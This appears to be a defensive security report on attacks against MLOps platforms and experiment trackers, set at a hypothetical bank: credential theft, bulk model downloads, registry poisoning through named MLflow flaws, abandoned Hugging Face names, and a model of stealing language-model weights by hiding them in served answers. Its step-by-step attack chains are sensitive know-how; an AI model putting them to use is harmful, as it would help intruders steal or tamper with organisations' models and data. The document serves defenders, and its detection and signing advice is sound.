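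In 2023, Protect AI described how an attacker who could only read files through MLflow might reach the company's cloud account:

1. The attacker reads the file that lists the machine's users and their home directories.
2. In those directories, the attacker looks for SSH keys and for the file where AWS's tools keep access keys. Protect AI released a program that automates both steps.
3. An SSH key lets the attacker log in to the server. The AWS keys let them open the S3 bucket from their own computer, without using MLflow again.

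Protect AI's researchers read an SSH key in their test, but they describe AWS keys only as a likely target. Constantin's *Protect AI Discovers AI Zero Day in Popular MLOps System* reports that seven in ten of the public MLflow servers Protect AI reviewed used S3. Many of those servers therefore probably had AWS keys on disk.

A server that gets its credentials from the metadata service doesn't need a key file, so part of the second step would fail. But an attacker who found an SSH key could log in and request the credentials from the metadata service, even if the server used the newer version of that service.

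Unlike temporary credentials, keys stored in a file usually work until someone revokes them. If the bank patched MLflow and removed the intruder but kept the old keys, the intruder could still open the bucket. Arghire quotes watchTowr's advice to check for exposed credentials as well as install the patch.

The intruder can take the database next. If the bank uses SQLite, the intruder only has to copy one file. If it uses PostgreSQL, the intruder already has the password and can connect from the tracking server. The database contains every experiment's settings and measurements, and the location of every run's files. In *Becoming the trainer*, Brett Hawkins of IBM's security-testing team X-Force Red points out that a model registry also shows an attacker which models performed best. At the bank, the `champion` alias would show which of several thousand files was the working fraud model.

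If the bank uses MLflow's gateway, the intruder can probably get the secrets stored there too, because the server has to be able to use them.

The intruder can copy models from the artifact store using the locations in the database and the server's storage credentials. If clients access the store directly, the server may have no storage credentials, and the intruder would have to steal a data scientist's.

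The artifact store holds only the datasets that training runs saved there, perhaps a sample of payments attached to each run. The training machine has to read the full records, so it is often a better target for an intruder who wants them. Hawkins found that environment variables on these machines frequently include credentials for tracking servers or for a company's main data stores.

In one of his scenarios, the attacker finds a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to change an MLflow project file. The company's automation later runs the new version on a SageMaker machine, which gives the attacker a command line there. The attack doesn't rely on a flaw in MLflow or SageMaker.

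### Two servers with different permissions

Suppose the bank has two MLflow servers, and an intruder takes over both. Server A has a role that can read every storage bucket in the bank's cloud account. Server B's role gives access only to the folder where that server keeps its artifacts. Each server has its own database, and neither machine holds any other cloud credentials.

| What the intruder looks for | Server A | Server B |
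|---|---|---|
| Database password and other secrets on the machine | Taken | Taken |
| Experiment records and file locations | Taken | Taken |
| Models and payment samples in the server's own folder | Taken | Taken |
| Other teams' models, in other folders | Taken | Out of reach |
| Full payment records, in another bucket | Taken | Out of reach |
| Backups of the bank's other systems | Taken | Out of reach |
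| Weights of the customer-service chatbot, in another bucket | Taken | Out of reach |

Server A's role is not far-fetched, since SageMaker's default role was once even broader.

Narrow permissions can't protect the files in server B's folder, because the server can't work without access to them. The bank can reduce what an intruder could take by keeping less there. Hawkins advises deleting old artifacts regularly, and the fraud team could stop attaching payment samples to its runs. If several teams share server B, an intruder gets all their models, so separate servers with separate roles would limit the damage further.

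The comparison would also change if an administrator had left a personal access key on server B while fixing a fault. The intruder would then have the administrator's permissions, however narrow the server's own role was.

Hawkins also recommends restricting which IP addresses can connect to the artifact store. Stolen credentials would then not work from the intruder's own computer. An intruder who still had access to the server could copy files through it, but this is slower and gives the bank another place to notice the traffic.

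### Theft with a valid login

An attacker with a data scientist's login can take models without breaking into a server. Hawkins and Thompson released a white paper, *Disrupting the Model*, in January 2025 and summarise it in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*. They assume that the attacker already has valid credentials, and their summary gives an example for each of the three platforms it covers.

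| Platform | How the attacker gets credentials | What the attacker copies |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into authorising the attacker's device, which yields an access token | Models |
| BigML | Finds an API key in a public code repository | Private training datasets |
| Vertex AI | Sends a phishing message, gains wider rights on the company network and takes a token from an engineer's workstation | Models |

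In each case the attacker then uses the platform's API to list what is available and download it. On Vertex AI, the attacker must first export the model to a storage bucket that the stolen credentials can open, then download it from there.

Hawkins and Thompson call this model extraction, a term that researchers also use for a different attack. An earlier paper, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction*, describes reconstructing models on BigML by sending them queries and studying the answers. That method produces an imitation and may need many queries, whereas an attacker with valid credentials can get the actual files.

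BigML's keys never expire, so a key that a developer accidentally published years ago may still work. Hawkins and Thompson recommend replacing keys often and using BigML's alternative keys, which can be limited to certain resources.

The researchers also released MLOKit, a program that automates these attacks so that companies can test their defences. According to Hawkins's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), the slides of a conference talk, version 1.0 came out in January 2025, and version 1.1 added attacks on MLflow and SageMaker in June. h4wkst3r's *MLOKit*, the documentation that Hawkins publishes under his username, covers version 1.2, which can also attack Palantir's AI platform. On that platform, MLOKit can list, download and upload datasets, but it doesn't handle models.

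In the MLflow attack, Hawkins began with a data scientist's Azure credentials. He used them to open a Jupyter notebook that contained an MLflow server's username and password in plain text. With that login, he listed the registered models and downloaded all the files for one of them. MLflow's default permissions would have allowed both actions.

The SageMaker attack required only read access to SageMaker and S3. Read access is enough to copy a model, so a company that gives a contractor or an auditor read-only permissions may be giving them its models. People who think of read-only access mainly as a way to prevent damage can easily miss this risk.

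### What attackers have taken so far

Hawkins reports that he and his colleagues have carried out these attacks on real companies' systems in exercises for clients. In Unit 42's test on Vertex AI, researchers also copied models and adapters from a project they controlled.

Reports of criminal attacks mostly describe the theft of credentials and computing power. Arghire's account of the August 2026 attacks on MLflow, for example, doesn't mention stolen models or datasets. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency on exposed AI services, including LiteLLM, a gateway to language models.

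Some attackers quickly move on to other machines. In an attack on Marimo, a Python notebook, the intruder got from the notebook server to an SSH bastion in eight seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026). A bastion is a machine that controls entry to a private network.

Credentials may be more useful to most criminals than a bank's fraud model. But the lack of reported model thefts is weak evidence that they don't happen, because a company can easily miss one.

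### Noticing a bulk download

CloudSEK's *AI infrastructure as a strategic target in modern cyber conflict* argues that a model download looks the same whether a data scientist or a foreign government's hacker makes it. This is broadly true of a single request made with a stolen login. A series of requests can reveal more, and Hawkins suggests looking for particular combinations in the logs.

| Platform | Log entries that may indicate model theft |
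|---|---|
| MLflow | A search of model versions, and requests to the `get-artifact` endpoint |
| SageMaker | `ListModels`, `DescribeModel`, `GetBucketVersioning` and `GetObject` from the same user and IP address within 24 hours |
| Azure Machine Learning | Reads of the workspace's models and datastores, and `GetBlob` in the storage logs |

The Azure entries come from Hawkins's search for attackers who replace a model. That search also looks for `PutBlob`, the entry for writing a file. An attacker who only copied the model should leave the other entries but not `PutBlob`.

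Hawkins's SageMaker search found the account he had used in his test. It would also find a data scientist who looked through the list of models and downloaded one as part of ordinary work. This may be why the security product described in Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious ML model download* rates its alert only "Informational".

The search could also miss the intruder on the bank's tracking server. An intruder who had copied the database would already know where the files were, so they could skip the steps that list and describe models. The storage logs would contain only file reads by the server's own role, which reads files all day.

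The bank would do better to look for things its staff and servers never do. For example, the tracking server's role should never open files from an address outside the bank's cloud network or read every model from the past three years in one night. The bank could also register a decoy model that no application uses and investigate any download of it.

This requires logs, which the bank may have to turn on. Hawkins advises enabling them for the artifact store, and Hawkins and Thompson recommend turning on Google Cloud's Data Access logs for Vertex AI. Storage logs matter most, because someone using direct access, a presigned link or stolen cloud credentials downloads the file without going through the tracking server.

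For MLflow itself, Hawkins gives start-up options that record each request, and recommends sending the logs to a central system, where an intruder on the server would find them harder to erase. But the options are for Gunicorn, the older web server, so using them on a current version would probably disable MLflow's protections against DNS rebinding and clickjacking. Recording requests on a proxy in front of MLflow would avoid this problem.

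One of Hawkins's suggested searches looks for MLOKit's name, which the program includes in its requests by default. This should catch a careless attacker, but anyone can change the name because the source code is public.

### The size of weights and the time to copy them

A bank can't revoke a stolen copy of its model weights the way it can replace a stolen password. Hawkins points out that a thief could use a stolen model to build a competing product or to find inputs that fool the model, and names fraud detection as an example. A criminal with the bank's fraud model could test thousands of made-up payments on their own computer, where the bank wouldn't see them, until they found a pattern that the model approved. Training a new model might not help much, since one trained on the same records would probably make many of the same mistakes.

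The time it takes to steal a model depends mainly on its size. A language model's weights often take up two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes. The times below are simple calculations that assume the thief can use the whole connection.

| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fraud model | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds |
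| Language model with 70 billion weights | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 3 hours |
| Language model with 1 trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |

An intruder could copy even the largest of these models from an ordinary storage bucket over a weekend. If a company has fine-tuned a public model and saved the changes as an adapter, the intruder may need to steal only the adapter, which is usually much smaller, and can download the public model legally.

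A company can slow theft by keeping the weights on machines that can't send files to the internet. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* presents a 2026 model of theft under this restriction, using figures roughly based on GPT-4. The thief controls a server that answers the public's questions and uses it to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. The theft takes *T* days, where *T* is the compressed size of the weights divided by the amount of data the thief can hide each day. If the company has the same chance *p* of noticing each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

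If the company has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a transfer that takes 100 days succeeds about 37% of the time. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size first shortens the transfer to 10 days and raises the chance of success to about 90%. The fixed daily chance is a simplification, because a thief who hides more data in each answer finishes sooner but is probably easier to notice.

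Another defence is to limit the total amount of data that can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. But the limit must leave room for the answers that legitimate users need. Text compresses very well, generally better than weights do, so a company that compresses its answers can set a lower limit without inconveniencing users. The paper also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

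Such a limit is harder to apply to an MLOps platform, where data scientists may download whole models to their laptops for their work. The bank would first have to move that work onto machines inside its cloud network. It could then set a limit of, say, one gigabyte a day, which would be plenty for a service that answers each payment query with a score. A thief would need at least 140 days to take the 70-billion-weight model, or 35 if they could compress it to a quarter of its size. The fraud model is only a twentieth of the daily limit, so the bank would still have to restrict who can read its file.

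## From a poisoned model registry to code running in production

An intruder who can read a model registry can copy the bank's fraud model, and one who can write to it can replace the model. Replacing it is called registry poisoning, and whoever loads the replacement runs the intruder's code or gets altered answers. The bank's payment application loads whichever version of `fraud-model` has the `champion` alias, so the intruder can change the model it uses without access to the application's machine.

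### Replacing a file or moving the alias

An MLflow model version is a database record that points to a folder of files. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148* describes a flaw that let a user create a version pointing to another person's private run and then read that run's files. An intruder who can write to such a folder can replace the model without changing the registry, so the version number, the alias and any tag recording that the model passed its tests stay the same.

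The intruder could instead upload a malicious model as version 11 and move the `champion` alias to it from version 10. Anyone looking at the registry could see the change, but making it takes only ordinary permissions. According to MLflow, adding a version and moving an alias both require permission to update the model, so anyone at the bank who is allowed to upload a new fraud model can also put it into production.

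Neither change takes effect until the application next loads the model. If it loaded version 10 this morning, it will probably keep that version in memory until it restarts. The intruder's code then runs with the application's permissions, which may include access to the payment database.

In HiddenLayer's 2024 tests, loading version 1 of a registered model by name was enough to run a harmless command hidden in it.

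### Malicious code and altered weights

An intruder could also retrain the fraud model to approve payments to certain accounts, then save it in the usual format without adding any code. Loading this model would be safe, but it would approve fraudulent payments to those accounts.

Altered weights don't give the intruder access to the machine, but they may be harder to notice than malicious code. Malicious code usually has to open a network connection or start another program, while a model that approves a few bad payments appears to be making ordinary mistakes. The intruder has to keep the model accurate on all other payments, or staff will see its performance drop.

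Hawkins and Thompson treat data poisoning as a separate attack, in which someone changes the records a model is trained on. The bank's own pipeline then trains the bad model and registers it in the normal way, so checking the registry for tampering would find nothing.

### How CVE-2026-2651 let users overwrite each other's models

Until version 3.10.0, anyone with an account on an MLflow server could replace other people's files through its multipart uploads. These uploads send a large file, such as a model, in parts, and MLflow has separate endpoints for them.

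SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-2651*, an AI-generated analysis that quotes the patch, traces the flaw to MLflow's login code, which listed the paths where the server must check a user's permission on the particular artifact. The list included the path for ordinary uploads, `/mlflow-artifacts/artifacts`, but not the one for multipart uploads, `/mlflow-artifacts/mpu/`. Any logged-in user could therefore make a multipart upload, even without permission on the artifact.

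Miggo's *CVE-2026-2651* identifies a second gap. The function that selects a permission check had none for POST, the type of web request that multipart uploads use. The patch changed both functions because adding the missing path to the list would not have been enough.

At the bank, the attack could have gone like this:

1. A marketing analyst, who can read every registered model by default, looks up which version of `fraud-model` has the `champion` alias and where its files are.
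2. The analyst starts a multipart upload to that location and sends a malicious model. The server writes it over the fraud team's file, using its own storage credentials.
3. The payment application restarts, asks for the champion version, and runs the analyst's code as it loads the file.

MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), the official record, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0. The attack works only under proxied access, which is MLflow's default. It matters mainly on servers with a login, because without one, strangers can already upload anything.

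The record lists versions up to 3.10.1.dev0 as affected, but also lists 3.10.0 as the version that fixed the flaw. According to the original bug report, listed on Vulners, the researcher tested a development build labeled 3.10.1.dev0. This probably explains the contradiction, since MLflow's developers had presumably moved on to that number before they finished 3.10.0.

*MLflow 3.10.0* (Lok, 2026) announced the release on 24 February, but the flaw was not published until 25 May, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026). For those three months, an administrator who put off the upgrade would have had no CVE to suggest that it was urgent. CISA added an assessment to the official record the day after publication, noting that a working demonstration existed, but recorded no attacks.

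For servers that can't be upgraded, SentinelOne suggests blocking the multipart path at a proxy or turning off proxied access. It also suggests giving users read-only roles where possible, but this probably wouldn't stop the attack, because the server didn't check roles on this path. Upgrading doesn't restore overwritten files, so the bank would also need to compare its registered models with copies it trusts.

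### JFrog's self-spreading attack

One poisoned registry could lead to others. JFrog describes an attack that spreads by itself through registries such as MLflow, Weights & Biases and ZenML:

1. The attacker uploads an attractive but malicious model to Hugging Face.
2. A data scientist downloads and loads it, which runs the attacker's code on a computer inside the company.
3. The code gets into the company's model registry. It may use a login stored on the computer, exploit a flaw, or find that the registry doesn't require a login.
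4. The code adds a back door to every model in the registry.
5. Colleagues and production servers fetch the latest models as part of their normal work.
6. Loading those models infects their machines too, and the attack continues from there.

JFrog presents this as a scenario and doesn't report running it from start to finish, but the individual steps are plausible. Hawkins and Thompson cite an attack involving more than 100 Hugging Face models that contained a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

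The fourth step depends on the code being able to change every model in the registry. When MLflow's login is on, a data scientist can by default change only their own models and those they have permission to edit. To infect the rest, the attacker would need an administrator's login, an open server or a flaw such as CVE-2026-2651.

JFrog also assumes that people load the infected models without checking them, and that the company's software allows models to run code. To reach a second registry, the code must infect a machine that can write to it. If the bank's teams all share one registry, the attack could reach many of the bank's computers but might well stop there. The attack would be more dangerous at a company that publishes its models, because customers could load them into their own systems.

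### Abandoned names in public catalogues

An attacker can sometimes replace a model without breaking into the registry, by taking over a name that its owner has given up. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how this happens on Hugging Face, where a model is identified by its author's account name followed by the model's own name. Suppose the bank's customer-service software downloads a public model called `SmallLab/complaints`. If SmallLab deletes its account, anyone can register the name SmallLab and upload a different model called `complaints`, which the bank's software will then download.

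The bank would probably notice a deletion, because its downloads would fail until someone registered the name again. A transfer is harder to spot. If another company buys SmallLab and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the bank's software keeps working. If the buyer then deletes the SmallLab account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the bank gets the attacker's model without interruption.

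Saraf and Balassiano, of Unit 42, tested this on two cloud catalogues. Google's Vertex AI offered several Hugging Face models that it marked as verified even though their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave them a command line in the model's container, which had limited access to the rest of the cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they got the permissions of the endpoint running the model.

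Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also offered models with abandoned names. A search of GitHub found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models. Some projects had the name as a default setting, so users could download the model without choosing it.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. An attacker might still succeed by registering a deleted name before the next scan.

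Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying the exact commit of a model as well as its name. A commit is a saved state of a repository, and its identifier depends on its contents. An attacker's new repository wouldn't contain the old commit, so the download would fail. They also recommend that companies scan important models and copy them to their own storage. The bank's software would then depend on the bank's own registry instead of on who owns a name on Hugging Face.

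### Weights-only formats and model scanners

No single defence covers every way of poisoning that registry.

| Defence | File replaced with one that runs code | Alias moved to a malicious version | Weights altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only format | Works if nothing else in the model's folder can run code | Works on the same condition | No protection |
| Scan at upload | Misses a later replacement | May detect the code | No protection |
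| Hash in the registry | Works if the attacker can't edit the registry | No protection | Works if the attacker can't edit the registry |
| Hash in the application's settings | Works | Works | Works for changes made after the bank records the hash |
| Signature from a chosen signer | Works | Works if the signer never signed that version | Works for changes made after signing |
| Separate permission to promote | No protection if the attacker can write to the files | Works | No protection if the attacker can write to the files |

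Safetensors, the weights-only format that JFrog recommends, stops an attacker from hiding a command in the weights file. But an MLflow model is a whole folder, and a file in it called `MLmodel` specifies how to load the rest. HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker adds a Python file to the folder and names it in `MLmodel`. MLflow imports that file when it loads the model, which runs the code in it even if the weights are in Safetensors.

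This flaw, CVE-2026-79721, has a severity score of 8.6. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026), a copy of the official record from 8 September, lists every version from 0.0.1 as affected and gives no fixed version. The optional strict setting in MLflow 3.18.0 should block the attack. The bank could also have the payment application read the Safetensors file with its own code instead of MLflow's loading function.

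Companies that need riskier formats can scan models for harmful code. JFrog suggests scanning regularly or before admitting a model, and gives picklescan, a free tool for examining pickles, as an example. A scan on admission wouldn't have caught a file that someone replaced later through CVE-2026-2651, so it would be safer to scan the copy that the application is about to load. A tool that examines only pickles would also miss HiddenLayer's 2026 attack, which puts its harmful code in an ordinary Python file.

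### Why a hash in the registry proves little

An intruder who controls the registry can replace a model and change its recorded hash to match, which was also a weakness of ClearML's hash check. An intruder who moves the alias to a malicious version doesn't need to change a hash, because that version already has a correct one.

Other registry records have the same weakness, and an intruder may be able to falsify them without full control. OSV's *CVE-2026-69146* (2026) describes a missing permission check in MLflow from version 3.13.0 until 3.15.0, which let any logged-in user add dataset records to another person's run. False records could have misled someone investigating a suspicious model about which data the fraud team had used to train it.

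A hash in the registry helps when the intruder can change files but not records. CVE-2026-2651 gave that kind of access, so comparing the fraud model with a hash in the database would have exposed the replacement. The bank would get better protection by putting the hash in the payment application's settings, which the registry's users can't edit. The application would then reject both a replaced file and a different version, but staff would have to update the application for every new model, which is the work that aliases are supposed to save.

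When the bank calculates the hash also matters. In Hadad's attack on Vertex AI uploads, a hash calculated on the data scientist's computer before the upload would have revealed the replacement, but one calculated by the registry afterwards would have matched the malicious file. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no criminal use of this attack.

To avoid flaws like the one in MLflow's download folders (CVE-2026-4137), the application should put the model in a folder that nobody else can change, check the hash of that copy, and load the same copy.

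### Signing models

With a digital signature, the bank does not have to update the application for every model. It can set the application to accept any model signed by its training pipeline.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way of doing this, from an industry group that works on open-source security. The signing program lists all the model's files with a hash for each, then signs the list with a private key. According to the documentation for its Python package, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the verification program first checks the signature, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. Because the list can cover configuration files as well as weights, a signature over the whole folder would also reveal a change to `MLmodel`.

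The signature is a separate file that can be stored beside the model, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. An intruder with write access can delete it or replace it with a valid signature made with their own key. The application must therefore reject unsigned models and accept only signatures from the expected signer. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) advises users to decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature.

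A private key is another secret that an intruder can steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes giving each training job a certificate that identifies the job or developer and lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log records every signature, so the bank could discover that an employee had signed a model without approval if it monitored the log. By default, an application would accept the model in the meantime.

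Signing can't show that a model is safe. If an attacker poisons the payment records or takes over the training job, the pipeline will sign the bad model like any other, so the bank should still scan and test signed models. A signature on the files also doesn't cover the alias, so an intruder could move `champion` back to a version that the bank signed two years ago and later withdrew because it missed a common type of fraud.

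HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Kaggle are adopting it. For its own models, the bank would have to add signing to its training pipeline and the check to its payment application.

### Separating promotion from uploading

MLflow uses one permission for uploading a version and moving an alias, so the bank can't grant them separately within one registered model. It could instead create two models, with data scientists uploading to `fraud-candidates` and only an automated release account able to update `fraud-model`. The release account should also create `fraud-model`, because MLflow automatically gives a model's creator full control of it.

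When the fraud team proposes a new version, the release account would check its signature, scan it and test it on payments that the team hasn't seen. It would then copy the files to a folder that only the release account can write to. If the approved version still pointed to the original training run, a data scientist could change the files after the tests.

On a shared MLflow server, CVE-2026-2651 would have defeated this arrangement, because it let any user overwrite files in the production folder through the server. A separate server for production models, with its own storage credentials and no accounts for data scientists, would have prevented that. An intruder would then have good reason to target the release account, so the bank should keep that account's credentials off data scientists' computers and require a second person to approve each promotion.

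## Hosted tracking services as stores of AI labs' research data

The bank in these examples keeps its training records on its own server, but most users of Weights & Biases keep theirs on that company's servers. Its customers have included some of the largest AI developers. An intruder who reads a lab's records may learn a lot about how the lab trains its models, even without copying any weights.

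### What a hosted tracker receives

When a training script uses Weights & Biases, the client library saves records in a local folder and copies them to the company's cloud. According to the company, the library automatically sends measurements of the machine, such as how busy its GPUs are, and everything the script prints, including error messages. It sends hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) only if the script logs them, but logging them is the main reason to use a tracker.

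Weights & Biases' documentation is inconsistent about source code. One page tells users to turn on the Code Saving setting to record the Git commit and any uncommitted changes. But a support article says the service logs code by default, and *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* says the library automatically collects the commit and the repository's address. A lab should assume it is sending this information unless it has turned code logging off, which an administrator can do for every team at once.

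A commit identifier is of little use to someone who can't open the repository. Uncommitted changes reveal more because they contain the lines a researcher has just edited, which may implement the idea the run is testing.

Comet, a competing tracker, also collects a lot by default. Comet (2026) lists the script or notebook history, uncommitted changes, hyperparameters and console output, and Comet's reference manual adds the machine's IP address and the username. The list also includes "model weights and biases", but for Keras models these are histograms showing how many weights fall within each range of values, which isn't enough information to rebuild a model.

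Users of Weights & Biases choose whether to upload datasets and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Other software can make that choice easy to overlook. One example is torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models. Users who follow PyTorch's instructions for an older version change one part of their configuration, and Weights & Biases then records the whole configuration and the checkpoints.

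Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, advises researchers to send the tracking service all of a script's arguments and the environment variables set by SLURM, a job scheduler for computing clusters. This makes faults easier to trace, but it also gives anyone who gets into the account a searchable table of settings.

The Weave toolkit from Weights & Biases can record prompts too. One publicly readable Weights & Biases record contains detailed instructions for a chatbot that answers questions about the company's software, followed by a page of documentation for it to use. A lab that recorded its own chatbot this way might be storing confidential instructions and its customers' messages.

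### What a rival could learn without the weights

Neptune, a third tracker, was popular with teams training large models. In *We are joining OpenAI*, its founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), quotes an OpenAI researcher's view that the lab's work "converts compute into understanding" and that metrics are where the two meet. A rival who read those metrics could learn some of what the lab had learned without paying for the compute.

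Labs often train a series of small models, plot each one's final loss against the compute used to train it, and extend the curve to predict how a much larger model will perform. A hosted tracker may hold every point on that curve, along with records of failed runs, which labs rarely publish. A rival who obtained those records could avoid repeating the failures.

The settings of a large run also reveal roughly how much computation it took. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token (piece of text) the model learns from. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic rate for one Nvidia H100 chip, 10,000 chips would need about 18 days. A government could use such figures to estimate how many chips a foreign lab has. Project names and dates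 might also reveal what the lab plans to release next.

A rival couldn't reproduce the model from these records alone. A setting called `new_mixer: true` means little without the code, and knowing a dataset's name doesn't give the rival the data. The records would be most useful to another lab with plenty of chips and skilled staff, which could test the ideas immediately. A criminal without a large cluster could do little except sell them.

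### Which AI developers have used these services

CoreWeave (2025), which rents computing power to AI labs, announced in March 2025 that it was buying the experiment tracker Weights & Biases. It said that more than 30 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), including OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, relied on the tracker as their "system of record". When the sale closed in May, Weights & Biases claimed it had supported nearly all the teams building leading language models. It also names EleutherAI, a group known for open-source models, and its *Customers & case studies* quotes a customer who credits the tracker with helping the EXAONE Deep language model succeed.

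Neptune also named OpenAI as a user, so OpenAI has used at least two of these trackers.

These are sales claims, and most don't show where the customer kept its records. OpenAI and Meta could have run the software on their own machines. Weights & Biases' *Deployment options*, however, lists Perplexity, an AI search company, among the teams on its shared cloud service.

### The sales of Weights & Biases and Neptune

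In a press release, CoreWeave said it had completed its purchase on 5 May 2025 and promised that customers could continue to use other cloud providers. In a separate post, it said the purchase "provides actionable insight into AI's highest-impact uses across the industry". This may mean only that CoreWeave would learn from having more customers, but neither company said in its announcement whether CoreWeave's staff could read customers' records. Those records could help CoreWeave predict how much computing a lab will need and identify which labs rent machines from its competitors.

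The sale of Neptune created a more direct conflict of interest because the buyer, OpenAI, was an AI lab. OpenAI (2025) announced the agreement on 3 December 2025. Neptune had already worked with OpenAI on tools for comparing thousands of runs and examining measurements from a model's individual layers. The Information reported that the price was under $400 million in stock, according to Verdict. Neptune would have to drop customers including Samsung Electronics and HP (Notes from Poland, 2025).

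Neptune (2025) promised not to transfer customers' content or personal information to OpenAI. It gave users of its hosted service until 5 March 2026 to export their records and said it would irreversibly delete any that remained. Customers could ask for earlier deletion.

This was a reasonable plan for keeping the records from a rival, but customers had to trust Neptune to carry it out. Neptune was also joining OpenAI, and deleting files couldn't erase what Neptune's employees had learned while helping customers. Neptune published instructions for moving to several other trackers, including Comet. Customers who chose another hosted service had to trust a new company with the same records.

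Neptune said it would make separate arrangements with companies that hosted its software themselves. It planned to delete the public copies of that software on 8 March. In its *Press Kit*, Neptune promised security fixes only until the end of service, so a company that kept running the software after that would probably have received no patches.

### Leaked API keys

A training script usually logs in to Weights & Biases with an API key. If a researcher publishes a script that contains the key, anyone who finds the key can use the researcher's account.

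GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that leaks of Weights & Biases keys on public GitHub tripled in 2025. The number of active developers on GitHub rose by only 33%, so GitHub's growth explains little of the increase. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services of all kinds that year. GitGuardian's *Weights & Biases API Key* reports 13.5 leaked Weights & Biases keys per million commits, although this may include keys that no longer work.

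Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes a month-long search for working secrets in public code. Weights & Biases keys were the most common secret in YAML files and shell scripts, and the third most common in Jupyter notebooks. Notebooks are especially risky because they save a program's output along with its code. In one example, a developer loaded a key safely from an environment variable, then printed the configuration, which saved the key in the notebook's output. Printing a key during a tracked run could also copy it into the tracker's console log.

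Employees' personal repositories contained 56% of the leaked secrets that could harm a company, so a lab that scans only its official repositories could miss most of its leaks.

Wiz later searched for secrets from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, excluding the few with no GitHub presence. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65% of the rest had leaked at least one working secret of some kind. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) dates the study to November 2025.

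At one leading AI company, which Wiz doesn't name, several employees had leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else used the keys. Almost half of its warnings to companies never reached the right person or got no reply, so some leaked keys may have kept working long after Wiz found them.

Wiz also lists Weights & Biases keys among the AI secrets that scanning tools most often miss. GitGuardian says the keys have no fixed prefix, which may be one reason. Without a familiar set of opening letters, a scanner can't easily tell a key from other strings of random characters.

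GitHub (2025) added the keys to its own scanner that autumn. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates* (2026) announced in March that its push protection, which blocks uploads of code containing secrets, would also cover them by default. This should reduce new leaks, but it doesn't revoke keys already in public repositories.

### Stolen accounts, public projects and provider breaches

An attacker can also steal an employee's login, as in the IBM researchers' attack on Vertex AI. Weights & Biases separates customers' data by team, so a stolen account should expose only the data of the employee's teams. This separation gives little protection if a lab puts all its researchers in one team.

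A researcher might also make a project public by mistake. Even in public projects, Weights & Biases hides the Git commit and the command that started the run from outsiders, but presumably not the charts, since people make projects public to share their charts. An administrator can make all of a team's projects private, which is safer than relying on every researcher to choose the right setting.

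An attacker could breach the provider without any customer making a mistake. The path traversal flaw in Weave, for example, was in Weights & Biases' own software. The exposure that Wiz found came from keys that a customer's employees had leaked, not from a break-in at the company.

### Shared, single-tenant and self-hosted versions

The number of customers exposed by a breach at the provider would depend on where they keep their records. Weights & Biases, for example, sells a shared service, a single-tenant service called Dedicated Cloud, and a version that customers run themselves.

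| | Shared service | Dedicated Cloud | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The provider's Google Cloud account | The provider's account on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure | The customer's own machines or cloud account |
| Who must patch it | The provider | The provider | The customer |
| Who could read the records | The customer's users and some of the provider's staff | The customer's users and some of the provider's staff | The customer's users and administrators |
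| Customers that a breach of one installation could expose | Potentially all of them | One | One |

According to Weights & Biases, each Dedicated Cloud customer has its own network, computing and storage. An attacker who exploited a flaw in one customer's installation therefore shouldn't be able to reach another customer's records. But the provider manages updates for all these installations, so an attacker who took over its update system might reach many customers at once. A malicious update could reach self-hosting customers too, though they could inspect it or delay installing it.

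According to Weights & Biases, customers of both hosted services can keep their artifacts in their own storage bucket. This gives a lab more control over its checkpoints and datasets. The lab gains less control over its other records, because the provider still hosts the database for Dedicated Cloud customers, according to Weights & Biases' *W&B Deployment Options* (2023). That database probably holds at least some of the settings and measurements that a rival would want.

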